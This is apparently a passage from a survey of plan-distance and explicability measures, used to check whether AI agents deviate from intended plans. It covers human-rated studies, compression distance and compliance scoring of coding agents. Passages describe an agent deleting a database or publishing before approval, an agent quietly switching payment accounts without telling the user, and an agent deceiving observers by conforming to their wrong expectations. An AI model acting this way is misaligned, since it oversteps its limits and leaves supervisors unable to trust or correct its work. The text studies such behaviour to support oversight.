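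## Comparing plans with what people expect

People reject a measure that ranks swapping one tool for an equivalent one as a larger deviation than deleting a database, so human judgement is already the standard for these formulas. It seems simpler to use that judgement directly by showing people some plans, asking what they think of them, and fitting the distance to their answers.

Comparing plans with what people expect is especially appealing when the question is what a principal intended, because no formula can determine that. For example, whether approval must come before publication depends on what the company wants, which nobody can work out by counting actions or facts. Researchers who design formulas face the same limit. Abdelwahed and colleagues call it a "subjective question" whether symmetrical plans, such as two that move the same crates with different trucks, should count as identical.

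Researchers still have to decide what to ask people. They have mostly asked whether the agent did what the person expected, which is not always what the person wanted.

### Two models of one agent

Explicability is how closely a plan matches what a human observer expects the agent to do. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) give the example of a robot that has to darken a room by adjusting the blinds, switching off the lights or breaking the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest plan, but people who share the room would much prefer either of the others.

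Explicable planning uses both the agent's own model and the model that the observer attributes to it. The planner looks for the plan *P* that minimizes

cost(*P*) + α · *d*(*P*, *Q*),

where *Q* is the plan the observer expects, *d* is a distance between plans, and the weight α determines how much extra cost the agent accepts to stay close to *Q*. Following *Q* exactly may be impossible or far too expensive.

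Having two models also helps with the missing safeguard in the running example. The company's model of the agent can include approval as a precondition of publishing, while the agent's own model shows that the software accepts unapproved reports.

Zhang and colleagues thought the observer's model was too hidden to write down, so they tried to do without it. They assumed that people make sense of a plan by labelling its actions with larger tasks, such as collecting or storing something. If a rover drives to a square and straight back, the return trip may not fit any task, so it gets no label. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. The researchers trained a statistical model on labelled plans to predict the labels for new ones, and a planner used these predictions to choose more explicable plans.

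In a test with a robot that built towers from blocks, 13 people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems. They could label 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans with a task, compared with 77.8% in the lowest-cost plans. On a ten-point scale of overall comprehensibility, the explicable plans averaged 9.65 and the lowest-cost plans 6.92. The labels show which actions people couldn't connect to a task, but not what they had expected the robot to do instead.

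### Fitting three distances to people's answers

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, did write down the observer's model, and used it to connect human judgements with the distances that planning researchers already had. The method works as follows:

1. A modeller writes the observer's model, and a planner finds its lowest-cost plans. These are the expected plans.
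2. For each plan of the agent's, a program finds the nearest expected plan, using a combination of action distance, causal-link distance and state-sequence distance.
3. People watch the agent's plan and mark each action as explicable or not. The plan's score is the share of its actions that they mark as explicable.
4. A regression model learns to predict the score from the three distances.

The fitted model then guides a search for new plans. The search extends the partial plan with the highest predicted score. Because that score can rise and fall as a plan grows, the search continues after finding the first complete plan, looking for better-scoring plans within a cost limit.

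Kulkarni and colleagues generated 40 plans for a simulated self-driving car to solve 16 driving problems, and showed them to 20 people with driving licences. Nineteen people judged eight plans each and one judged seven, which gave 159 samples.

The same people answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 agreed it should signal before changing lanes, and 16 agreed it should otherwise keep to the centre of its lane. The modeller built the observer's model from the majority answers and left out two questions on which opinion was divided.

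The other study used a robot that delivered parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. A domain expert supplied both models. In the observer's model, carrying a cup and a device together had a higher cost because the drink might spill. Two people labelled each plan, giving 40 samples.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared several regression methods by R², the share of the variation in people's scores that a model accounts for. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

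| Method | Car | Delivery robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| AdaBoost | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Single decision tree | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Ridge regression multiplies each distance by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts plans by a series of thresholds.

The researchers then used the random forest to plan for new problems and asked people to score the results. On 13 car problems, ten people gave the explicable plan a higher score than the lowest-cost plan every time. The explicable plan cost more on seven of these problems and the same on the other six. On eight delivery problems, nine people also gave the explicable plans higher scores. These plans cost more whenever there were drinks to deliver, since the robot had to make several trips. People gave the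 lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on devices.

These appear to be the only studies that test distances between plans against people's ratings. Abdelwahed and colleagues assessed their own measures against a domain modeller's intuition on a handful of example plans. They suggest combining several measures, which Kulkarni and colleagues did.

### How much the fit proves

Kulkarni and colleagues report an R² of 0.90 after training and don't mention holding back any plans to test the model, so the figure isn't strong evidence that the three distances capture human judgement. A random forest can come close to memorizing its training data, and these 159 samples contain at most 40 different inputs, because people who judged the same plan were judging the same three distances. Holding back random samples wouldn't have helped much, because most of them would have come from plans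 that were also in the training data. A fair test would hold back all the plans for some of the problems.

The delivery results look even less stable. A single decision tree did better than AdaBoost on the car data but much worse on the robot data. With only 40 samples, a few unusual ratings could produce that difference.

The fit also doesn't show which distance matters. Ridge regression would give each distance a weight, but it accounts for only about half of the variation in one study and less than a third in the other. The random forest has no fixed weights, and Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how much each distance contributed or how well the search would do with only one of them. A random forest also doesn't guarantee that a plan further from the expected one gets a lower score, though a supervisor who sets a maximum distance would assume it does.

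The score gives every action equal weight. If people objected only to the deletion in DELETING, the plan would score 0.80, and so would a plan with a puzzling but harmless fifth step. The three distances can't correct this because, as these studies calculate them, all three are the same for DELETING as for a plan that writes a line to a log file instead of deleting the database. Any model fitted to those distances must give both plans the same score, no matter how many people rate them.

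The results on new problems are more convincing, since people rated plans that the search had not seen in training. People tended to find plans with higher predicted scores less strange than the optimal plan. But these results also depend on expected plans that the researchers constructed. In the delivery study, the expert assumed that people would worry about spilled drinks, and the raters evidently did. It is much harder to guess what a company expects from an agent with hundreds of tools.

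Questionnaires can also introduce errors. In the published tally, 15 of the 20 drivers wanted the car to wait at a four-way stop until the intersection was clear, and five wanted it to go when its turn came. But the text describes an observer's model built on the answer only five drivers gave. Either the tally or the text is presumably wrong, and the choice of answer affects which plans count as expected and therefore every distance calculated from them.

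### Signalling before or after a lane change

Kulkarni and colleagues give an example in which the order of the actions determines whether a plan is explicable. A car needs three sideways moves to change lanes. Its plan is explicable if it signals before the moves, but inexplicable if it signals after them, because the signal is then no use to other drivers.

The two plans have the same actions, so their action distance is 0. In a simple model that records only the car's position and whether the signal is on, their state-sequence distance is 0.75, because the plans have no facts in common after each of the first three actions and match after the fourth. But a state-sequence distance also penalizes changes of order that nobody minds.

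The observer's model can distinguish these cases. If the observer has no view on whether the charts or the tables come first, both orders are among the model's optimal plans, so both count as expected and the agent's plan is at distance 0 from one of them. If the model requires a signal before a lane change, no expected plan puts the signal after the lane change. The same method would distinguish REORDERED from a harmless swap, as long as the modeller knew that the company expected approval to come first.

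Most of the useful information in this example therefore comes from the observer's model, and the regression adds little. All 20 drivers had already said the car should signal first. A supervisor who knew that could check directly whether the car signals first.

### When expectations are wrong

A principal's expectations can differ from their preferences. *Explicability?* (2018) contrasts a person who doesn't want a robot to vacuum while they are asleep with one who doesn't expect a robot to be designed to vacuum at odd hours. Both would object to vacuuming at 3 a.m., but only the first has a preference against it. The paper acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which kind of objection someone has.

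Surprising plans can serve people better than expected ones. In the block-building test by Zhang and colleagues, heavy and light blocks looked the same, but heavy ones took the robot more effort to lift. When a heavy block stood to one side, the plan that took the least effort was to leave it there and build on top of it. The explicable plan took more effort because it moved the heavy block, which observers didn't know was heavy. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a self-driving car that can change lanes safely with sharp, precise movements. A passenger who assumes the car has human driving abilities may find this reckless.

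In these cases, meeting expectations only makes the plan somewhat less efficient. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang studied a case where meeting expectations was dangerous. A simulated car is driving in sleet when the car ahead suddenly slows down. Participants saw how well the brakes worked on a normal road and then picked the clip that matched what they expected in sleet. Twelve of the 14 valid participants expected the brakes to work effectively, but the brakes did not.

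Gong and Zhang avoided having to write the observer's model. They showed participants pairs of clips, asked which was more expected, and learned from the answers how likely people thought each trajectory was. Their agent maximizes its expected reward minus λ times the divergence

*D* = Σ *p*(τ) log( *p*(τ) / *q*(τ) ),

where τ runs over possible trajectories, *p*(τ) is the probability that the agent follows τ, and *q*(τ) is the probability that the observer assigns to it. *D* is 0 when the two always agree. It becomes large when the agent often does things that the observer considers almost impossible.

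The reward reflected what participants had said was important in driving, above all the distance to the car ahead. Eleven new participants, who knew the road was sleety, rated three agents from 1 to 10.

| Agent trained on | Behaviour | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectations only | braked and stayed in its lane | 5.9 |
| Reward only | steered into another lane at once | 5.0 |
| Both | braked, then steered into another lane | 7.6 |

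The agent trained only on expectations came dangerously close to the car ahead, yet people rated it slightly higher (5.9) than the agent that steered away at once (5.0). Gong and Zhang note that this contradicts the priorities people had stated, and attribute it to participants' mistaken belief that the brakes would work. The difference in ratings is weak evidence, though, because ratings of each agent varied widely and the paper reports a significant difference among the three agents overall but no tests between pairs. That 12 of 14 people believed the brakes would work is stronger evidence, and it is enough to show that a plan can match expectations closely and still be unsafe.

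For this reason, later work adds a separate safety bound. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) lets someone specify the bound, and the planner looks for expected behaviour within it. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) continue this approach and explain that an expert provides the bound. The expert's judgement then overrides the observer's on safety, so the distance from expectation no longer has to capture everything the principal wants.

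A plan can also match expectations only because the observer can't see all of it. In an example from *SPEAR* (2026), a user asks an agent to book a flight for a conference. The agent finds that the company's payment account has expired, pays another way and reports that everything is done. The user gets the flight and never learns about the switch. A score based on what the user saw would be perfect. Kulkarni and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people every action, but few principals would want to review an agent's work that closely.

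### Expecting an outcome instead of a plan

The principal's expectations may be more reliable when they concern the result. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) aim to produce the outcome the user expected, though the behaviour "may look nothing like what the user expected".

Their example is a household robot that has to make tea. The user describes a plan in which the robot fetches the ladder, climbs up to the good tea leaves, and makes the tea with them. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot's own easiest plan would use some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, which would achieve the stated goal but not what the user wanted.

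The robot can learn more by simulating the user's plan in the user's model of the robot. The resulting state contains everything that the user expected to be true at the end, including the good leaves in the tea and the use of the ladder. If *G* is the stated goal, *G*\* the true goal and *E* the expected final state, then

*G* ⊆ *G*\* ⊆ *E*.

The robot can therefore limit its questions to facts that are in *E* but not in *G*. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that asking whether the stated goal is complete wouldn't work, because people leave out what they can't imagine going differently. For example, someone asking for tea wouldn't think to specify that it should contain water.

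In the running example, the stated goal is *approved* and *published*. Simulating the intended plan adds three facts that might also matter: the database, the figures and the report. REORDERED and SUBSTITUTED end with all five facts true, so they achieve the true goal whichever of the three it includes. DELETING ends without the database, so the agent would have to ask before choosing that plan, even though nobody listed the database as something to protect.

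The method still misses the late approval unless the modeller turns the required order into a goal fact. It checks only that the expected facts are present, so it would pass an agent that also sent the figures to a competitor.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, also cover states that the user wants to avoid. They represent an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits certain states. The frequency must be zero for forbidden states and above zero for states the agent should reach. The user chooses a reward that would lead to the right behaviour in the user's model of the agent. The reward is misspecified if an optimal policy in the agent's model violates any expectation.

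In the simplest case, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the user has confused them. Any reward that seems right to the user makes the agent press the switch the user believes is safe. The agent then does exactly what the user expected but reaches the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single reward that works in both models. In this example, their conclusion depends on the agent being unable to act in the end states, so that rewards apply only to pressing the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there.

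Their program starts from the user's reward and the user's model of the agent. It identifies the states that no optimal policy in that model visits, which might be forbidden, and those that every optimal policy visits, which might be goals. It then looks for a policy in the agent's own model that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals. If there isn't one, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict.

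In five kinds of grid world, the program asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the type and size of the grid. A modified version of an earlier method, inverse reward design, asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new program is guaranteed to violate none, but only because it had the user's model and a simulated user answered its questions correctly. The experiments involved no people, and a real user who is wrong about what the agent can do is unlikely to describe that mistake perfectly.

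### How well people can predict an agent

All these methods assume that people have reasonably definite expectations, which is more likely for a car changing lanes than for a language-model agent. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, a 2025 study in which 31 people tried two agent systems, found that users' mental models often didn't match the agents. The study links this mismatch to hidden plans and boundaries and to agents working alone for long stretches.

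*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measured how well people could predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation from the model and 63.4% with one. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study tested predictions of answers, not plans, but it suggests that an explanation can make people more confident in their expectations without making them much more accurate.

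Expectations also change with experience. *Explicability?* suggests that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks. This is convenient for a supervisor, but it is also a problem because people can get used to harmful behaviour too. If an agent deleted the database after every job, the company's staff might come to expect it, and DELETING would then be perfectly explicable but still just as harmful.

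An agent that can predict what people expect can also exploit those expectations. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the mental models used to make behaviour understandable to people can also help an agent deceive them. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the extreme case of an agent that deceives people by conforming to their wrong expectations. Rewarding an agent for a high explicability score gives it a reason to do this whenever correcting the observer would lower the score.

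*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that assistants should largely avoid surprising their users, but can pursue a strategy the user hadn't anticipated if they check in about it. A large distance from the expected plan would then be a reason to ask the principal whether the surprise is welcome. Asking would suit the agent that switched payment accounts, since a booking can usually wait for an answer. But a car reacting to sudden braking in sleet has no time to ask, so its designers have to decide in advance when it should ignore what its passengers expect.

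## When the measures disagree

The running example shows how far the measures can diverge. This table gives the distance of each altered plan from the intended one.

| Plan | Actions | Causal links | State sequence | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REORDERED | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| SUBSTITUTED | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| DELETING | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 or 0.04 | 0.20 or 0 |

Where DELETING has two values, the first is calculated with the full penalty or all facts, and the second with the held state or only the goal facts.

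Measured by actions, the harmless plan SUBSTITUTED is more than three times as far from the intended plan as the plan that deletes the database. Only the state-sequence measure detects the late approval in REORDERED. Each plan has a distance of 0 on at least one measure, so someone free to choose the measure could defend any of them.

Simple ways of combining the measures don't fix this. Taking the largest distance in each row gives 0.10 for REORDERED, 0.80 for SUBSTITUTED and 0.20 for DELETING, which ranks the harmless plan worst. Taking the smallest gives 0 for all three.

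The state sequence does best here because it accepts SUBSTITUTED and flags the other two, though it would also flag a harmless swap. The example is invented, so it shows only that the measures can disagree, not how often they do on ordinary planning problems.

### Plans forced apart

Srivastava and colleagues compared action, state-sequence and causal-link distance on the same six delivery problems. They used GP-CSP, a planner that turns a planning problem into a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules about which values can go together. In GP-CSP, each variable stands for a fact at a particular step, and its value is the action that makes the fact true. One special value means that the fact is false, and another means that it is still true from an earlier step.

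A solution to such a problem contains everything needed to compute the three distances. The values give the plan's actions, and the variables whose facts are true give the plan's states. A fact and the action that produced it form half of a causal link. To complete the link, the program looks for a later action that needs the fact.

The planner searched for plans one at a time, requiring each new plan to be at least a distance *d* from every earlier one. The researchers also tried finding all the plans at once, but this solved far fewer problems. They varied *d* from 0.01 to 0.95 and increased the number of plans until the planner failed.

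Large action distances were evidently the hardest for GP-CSP to achieve. It solved 237 settings (combinations of minimum distance and number of plans) when it enforced action distance, 462 with state-sequence distance and 565 with causal-link distance. With a minimum distance of 0.5, it found at least two plans for only one of the six problems using action distance, compared with four using state-sequence distance and three using causal-link distance.

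The researchers then measured each set of plans with the other two distances. Each number in this table is the average ratio of the column's distance to the distance the planner enforced.

| Enforced distance | Actions | States | Causal links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 1 | 1.26 | 1.99 |
| States | 0.49 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Causal links | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1 |

Plans that were forced apart in their actions ended up even further apart in their states and causal links, while forcing plans apart in their states or links left them only about half as far apart in their actions. This is a good reason to enforce action distance when the goal is varied plans.

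It is much less useful to a supervisor, who needs to know whether a plan that is close to the reference on one measure is also close on the others. The experiment studied plans that the planner had generated to be different, and it reported averages. Two individual plans can still be close on one measure and far apart on another, as when a car signals before changing lanes in one plan and after in the other.

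Plans that are far apart in actions can still be close in states. SUBSTITUTED, for example, has an action distance of 0.67 but a state-sequence distance of 0. Such cases are probably rarer in delivery problems, because the state usually records where each vehicle is, so using a different truck changes the state.

### What the ratios measure

The ratio of 1.99 between causal links and actions may come mostly from how links are counted. A link involves two actions and survives only if both do. If an agent replaces one action in twenty, 95% of the actions survive but only about 90% of the links. For small changes, causal-link distance should therefore be roughly twice action distance, whatever the plans are for. The ratio in the other direction, 0.46, is also close to the 0.50 that a simple difference in scale would produce.

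The same maximum is therefore stricter for causal links than for actions. A supervisor who allows 0.2 by links allows about as much change as one who allows 0.1 by actions.

A difference in scale explains the results for states less well. If state-sequence distance were always 1.26 times action distance, plans forced apart in states would be 0.79 times as far apart in actions, but the experiment found 0.49. Differences in plan length may be part of the reason. Srivastava and colleagues observed that state-sequence distance depended heavily on how much the plans differed in length, which makes sense because they used the full penalty. When the plans had similar numbers of steps, state-sequence distance tended to be the smallest of the three distances.

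In the baseline test, which is closer to a supervisor's situation, the solver made random choices and had no minimum distance to enforce. Depending on the problem, the closest two plans in a set were on average 0.04 to 0.13 apart by actions, 0.04 to 0.15 by states and 0.14 to 0.46 by causal links. Causal links again gave the largest distances, two to four times those for actions, while states and actions gave similar distances. The comparison is rough because the sets differed in size.

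There is also some doubt about which formula the experiment used. The 2007 paper divides the number of unshared actions by the combined length of the two plans. Nguyen and colleagues reprint the same results next to the Jaccard formula, which divides by the number of distinct actions. For two ten-action plans that share nine actions, the first formula gives 0.10 and the second gives 0.18. If the experiment didn't use the same formula for all three distances, the ratios partly reflect the difference between formulas.

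### Small examples where the measures conflict

Srivastava and colleagues also give an example of two plans that have the same states but little else in common. Both plans have three steps and achieve the same three goals. Plan A's actions are independent of one another. Plan B starts with the same action, but its second and third actions differ from Plan A's, and each depends on the result of the action before it.

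The plans pass through the same states, so their state-sequence distance is 0. But they share only one of their five distinct actions and two of their twelve distinct links, which gives an action distance of 0.80 and a link distance of 0.83.

Here the causal links contain useful information that the states leave out. If the first action fails, the other two can still achieve their goals in Plan A, but neither can go ahead in Plan B. Both plans produce the same states when every action succeeds, so comparing those states can't show that Plan B is more fragile.

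The measures can also disagree about how far apart two very different plans are. In the example from Nguyen and colleagues, the two plans with no actions in common have an action distance of 1, the maximum, but a state distance of only 0.72 or 0.5, depending on the convention.

#### One delivery, two alternatives

Abdelwahed and colleagues' crate-moving plans are a better test for supervision, because two alternatives are compared with the same reference plan. The reference uses one of two trucks to move three crates. The first alternative uses the other truck, which the researchers regarded as equivalent. The second leaves one crate hanging from a hoist until the last step, which they regarded as clearly different.

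Their results are similarities, which this table converts to distances from the reference.

| Measure | Other truck | Crate set down last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 0.75 | 0 |
| Flexibility | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| States | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Subgoal order | 0 | 0.33 |

Action distance and subgoal order rank the alternatives in opposite orders. Nine of the reference plan's 15 actions name the truck, so using a different truck changes all nine. The two plans share six of their 24 distinct actions, a similarity of 0.25. Their similarity by subgoal order is 1, because they achieve the same goals at the same steps.

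State distance hardly separates the alternatives. A maximum distance of 0.20 would reject the plan with the other truck and accept the one with the hanging crate, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The plan with the other truck has a state similarity as high as 0.79 only because most facts in this problem don't concern the trucks. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the measure captures this kind of equivalence by accident, when facts about the trucks are a small enough share of the state. If the model also recorded each truck's fuel and mileage, the equivalent plan would probably have a larger state distance.

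Comparing distances across different problems is even less reliable. The two air travel plans that differ only in when the plane refuels are 0.67 apart by actions and 0.44 by states. Their state distance is more than twice that between the reference delivery and the one with the hanging crate. The air travel plans are shorter, so each difference adds more to the distance.

#### A relation that holds in one direction

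Landmark distance has a clearer relation to action distance. Bryce found that a high landmark distance implies a high action distance, but not the reverse.

This helps a supervisor who sets a maximum action distance. If plans with different landmarks nearly always have different actions, then a plan whose actions are close to the reference will usually satisfy its landmarks in the same way, so the maximum would limit landmark distance too. The protection is modest, though, because DELETING has a landmark distance of 0, which is within any limit.

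### Comparing plans by compression

Goldman and Kuter (2015) objected in *Measuring Plan Diversity* that earlier measures lacked a theoretical basis and could give inconsistent results on the same plans. Goldman and colleagues later pointed out that action distance ignores order and gives every replacement the same weight.

Goldman and Kuter proposed measuring the distance between two plans by how surprising one is to someone who already knows the other. They based this on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given text. If a short program can turn the first plan into the second, the second contains little new information, so the plans are close.

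No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the method uses an ordinary file compressor. *Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications* (2012) explains that the length of the compressed file approximates the complexity from above. The compressor finds one short description of the text, but there may be a shorter one.

Let *C*(*x*) be the compressed length of the text of plan *x*, and *C*(*xy*) the compressed length of both texts joined together. The normalized compression distance is

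NCD(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Suppose two plans compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 550 bytes together. The distance between them is (550 − 400)/500, or 0.30. If the plans had nothing in common, they would compress to about 900 bytes together, and the distance would be about 1. If they were identical, the second copy would add almost nothing to the compressed size, and the distance would be close to 0.

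A compression-based distance handles both problems reasonably well. Replacing "truck1" with "truck2" leaves most of the text unchanged, so the compressor can reuse it. Rearranging the steps breaks up the passages the plans share, so order affects the distance somewhat.

#### Results and weaknesses

Goldman and colleagues compared compression distance with action distance on the plans that LPG produced when it replanned Openstacks problems from scratch. They found action distance much less stable and used only compression distance from then on. But stability is a weak reason to prefer a measure, because a measure might vary less either because it is more reliable or because it responds less to real differences between plans.

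Using compression distance, they found that repair changed plans less on average than replanning did, as Fox and colleagues had found by counting actions. Two measures can therefore rank individual plans differently and still agree on which method changes plans less on average.

Outside planning, the method has a mixed record. Merivuori and Roos, in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*, discuss using it to reconstruct the family tree of documents that people copied and altered. In earlier tests, a compression-based program did well on simple cases but gave unsatisfactory results on a more complex and realistic set. This is discouraging for plan comparison, since a changed plan is also an altered copy.

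The choice of compressor can also matter, and Goldman and Kuter examined several. Short plans are a particular problem, because a compressor adds a fixed overhead to every file and short plans contain little repetition to compress. The four steps of the running example are probably too few for a meaningful result.

A more basic weakness is that compression compares only the text of the plans. If an agent sends a report to an outside address that differs from the intended one by a single letter, the distance barely changes. If it replaces a tool with an equivalent one from another supplier, the distance can be large because the names may have nothing in common. Adding "delete database" to a plan of 200 steps increases the compressed size by a few bytes, about as much as adding "write log entry". Compression therefore makes action distance less crude, but it still doesn't account for what the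 actions do.

### Five causes of disagreement

Most of these disagreements come from five kinds of change. A measure can be wrong by giving a distance above 0 to a change the principal wouldn't mind (a false alarm) or a distance of 0 to a harmful change (a miss). The table uses outcome distance over all facts.

| Change | Actions | Causal links | State sequence | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
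| Equivalent tool | false alarm | false alarm | correct | correct |
| Different order | misses harmful changes | misses those that alter no link | false alarm if harmless | misses harmful changes |
| Padding | false alarm | usually correct | false alarm | false alarm if the step leaves a trace |
| Interchangeable resource | false alarm | false alarm | small false alarm | small false alarm |
| Side effect | detects it, but scores it like padding | misses it | detects it, often weakly | detects it |

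#### Equivalent tools and interchangeable resources

Substitutions mostly cause false alarms, because action distance and causal-link distance identify actions by name. A false alarm is annoying, but a person can usually dismiss it by looking at the plan.

Two tools can seem equivalent only because the model omits a difference between them. If extract requires an employee's password and the model leaves this out, SUBSTITUTED still has a state-sequence distance of 0, but that is now a missed deviation rather than a correct result. The large action distance, which looked like a false alarm, would have given the company a reason to check.

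Resources such as trucks raise the same problem. Switching to a different truck is harmless only if nobody else is waiting for the original one, and in the example from Babli and colleagues, another agent was. Comparing only the first agent's plans cannot show whether anyone is waiting.

#### Reordering

Action distance and state-sequence distance make opposite errors about the order of steps. Action distance ignores order, so it never raises a false alarm over a reordering but misses every harmful one. State-sequence distance detects the late approval but also flags harmless swaps. Causal-link distance can get both cases right, but only if the model includes the dependency that makes the order important.

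#### Padding

Padding is the best-documented cause, because planners that search for varied plans produce so much of it. Roberts and colleagues found plans with 10 to 30 unnecessary actions. They also ran a version of LPG that looks for plans whose actions differ by a distance of at least 0.5. In the Depot domain, it produced 18,038 plans, 17,991 of them unique, but the average parsimony ratio was 0.53, meaning only about half of a typical plan was necessary. The problem varies by domain, and in Rover the ratio was 0.95.

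Padding may explain why two groups reached opposite conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues found that a random search produced less varied plans than one guided by distance. Roberts and colleagues found that, in all but one domain, their random search produced more varied plans than their own guided searches. They suggest that the guided planner in the earlier work had added more unnecessary actions than the random one, which would have inflated the distances between its plans.

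Srivastava and colleagues had already noticed that sometimes nearly all the difference between two plans came from the longer one. To fix this, they split action distance into two parts, one for actions found only in the first plan and one for actions found only in the second, and required each part to reach a certain share of the minimum distance. With a share of one third, LPG solved 109 settings of a large delivery problem, only one fewer than without the requirement.

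A supervisor could use the same split to distinguish missing actions from extra ones. SUBSTITUTED has a distance of 0.33 for each. DELETING has 0 for missing actions and 0.20 for extra ones, which means the agent did everything in the intended plan and something more.

#### Side effects

Side effects cause the most serious misses, since causal-link distance and outcome distance over the goal facts are both 0 for DELETING. The other measures detect the deletion, but their scores would be nearly the same if the side effect were an extra line in a log file.

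#### Reading the distances together

Reporting the distances separately is more informative than combining them into one number. If only the state-sequence distance is above 0, the agent probably changed the order of its steps. If the plans differ in actions and links but not in states, it probably used equivalent tools. If the action distance comes only from extra actions and the final states differ, the agent did something extra that had a lasting effect.

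The supervisor can use each pattern to decide what to check next. If the order changed, the supervisor can list the facts that became true in a different sequence, which for REORDERED are *approved* and *published*. If an action was added, the supervisor can list the facts that differ at the end, which for DELETING is only the database. The patterns can't show whether a change is harmful, but a person who knows what the company wants could judge that from either list in a few seconds.

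## Measuring deviation in language-model agents

To list the facts that an added action changed, a supervisor needs a written description of what each action does. This usually doesn't exist for a language-model agent that uses software tools. The agent acts by writing text or code, so two runs can do the same things in different words. One script can also do the work of ten planned steps, or delete a database while doing it. And the agent may never write down a plan, because it often chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one.

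The same agent may also take a different route each time it does a task. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 497 tasks. With DeepSeek-R1, all three runs had the same outcome on only 287 tasks. Some of the distance between a run and its reference is therefore due to chance, and a tester needs several runs to find out how much.

Most of the 2026 studies get around the missing action model by sorting actions into broad categories or asking another language model whether two steps mean the same thing. Others check only the result.

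### A plan set by the operator

Companies that build coding agents often put a plan in the agent's standing instructions. In SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit code, the plan is to find the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test, change the code, and then test the change, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent running on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each agent worked under eight settings. It had the standard plan, no plan, or the standard plan with one of six changes: reproduction removed, validation removed, extra runs of existing tests added, a final summary added, the code change moved before reproduction, or a reminder added every five steps.

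A program assigned each action to a phase of the plan and calculated three scores:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- Order looks at when each phase first appears. It is the length of the longest list of phases in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan or the run, so it falls when the agent adds phases.

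Overall compliance is the cube root of the coverage, fidelity and order scores multiplied together. These are older measures applied to phases instead of actions. Coverage times fidelity equals one minus the Jaccard distance between the phases in the plan and those in the run, and the order score is a form of Patrón and Birch's longest common subsequence.

The cube root makes the result lenient. In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds the files, changes the code and submits its work without testing it. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is 0.63. An agent that completes every step, but starts with the tests instead of the files, gets 0.91.

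To check the program, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand. Their agreement with each other and with the program, measured by kappa, was 0.99. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. However, the researchers sampled the first action in each of the four phases from 80 runs, so every sampled run must have contained all four phases. The check therefore provides little evidence about runs in which the program reported a missing phase.

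#### Obedience and habit

All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan, with the sharpest drop for DeepSeek-R1. But the agents still followed parts of the standard plan when they hadn't been given it, presumably because of their training. Devstral-small mostly went through all four phases in the usual order. An agent can therefore score high on compliance because of its training, even if it isn't following the plan it was given.

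The altered plans help to separate the two. When the instructions put the code change before reproduction, Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway, and its order score was 0.75 on solved tasks and 0.71 on unsolved ones. But as the paper describes the rules, a new test counts as reproduction only if it comes before the first code change, and as validation if it comes later. Unless the program used other rules for this setting, an agent that followed the instructions exactly would also have lost points.

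Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more on tasks they solved than on tasks they failed, but the other two models did not. GPT-5 mini tended to comply more on the tasks it failed, because it skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. But part of that harm was technical, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 tasks when its plan lacked the reproduction phase.

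Reminders increased the number of solved tasks for all four models, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers observed that reminders kept agents out of unrelated directories. The score can't detect this improvement because it counts reading any file as navigation, whether or not the file matters. The researchers recommend using compliance as a warning signal, not a target to maximize.

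### The agent's own declared plan

When an agent announces a plan, its actions can be compared with that plan, and a principal who has read and accepted the plan could reasonably hold the agent to it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to such plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* Three models each wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in view. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and from two collections of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena.

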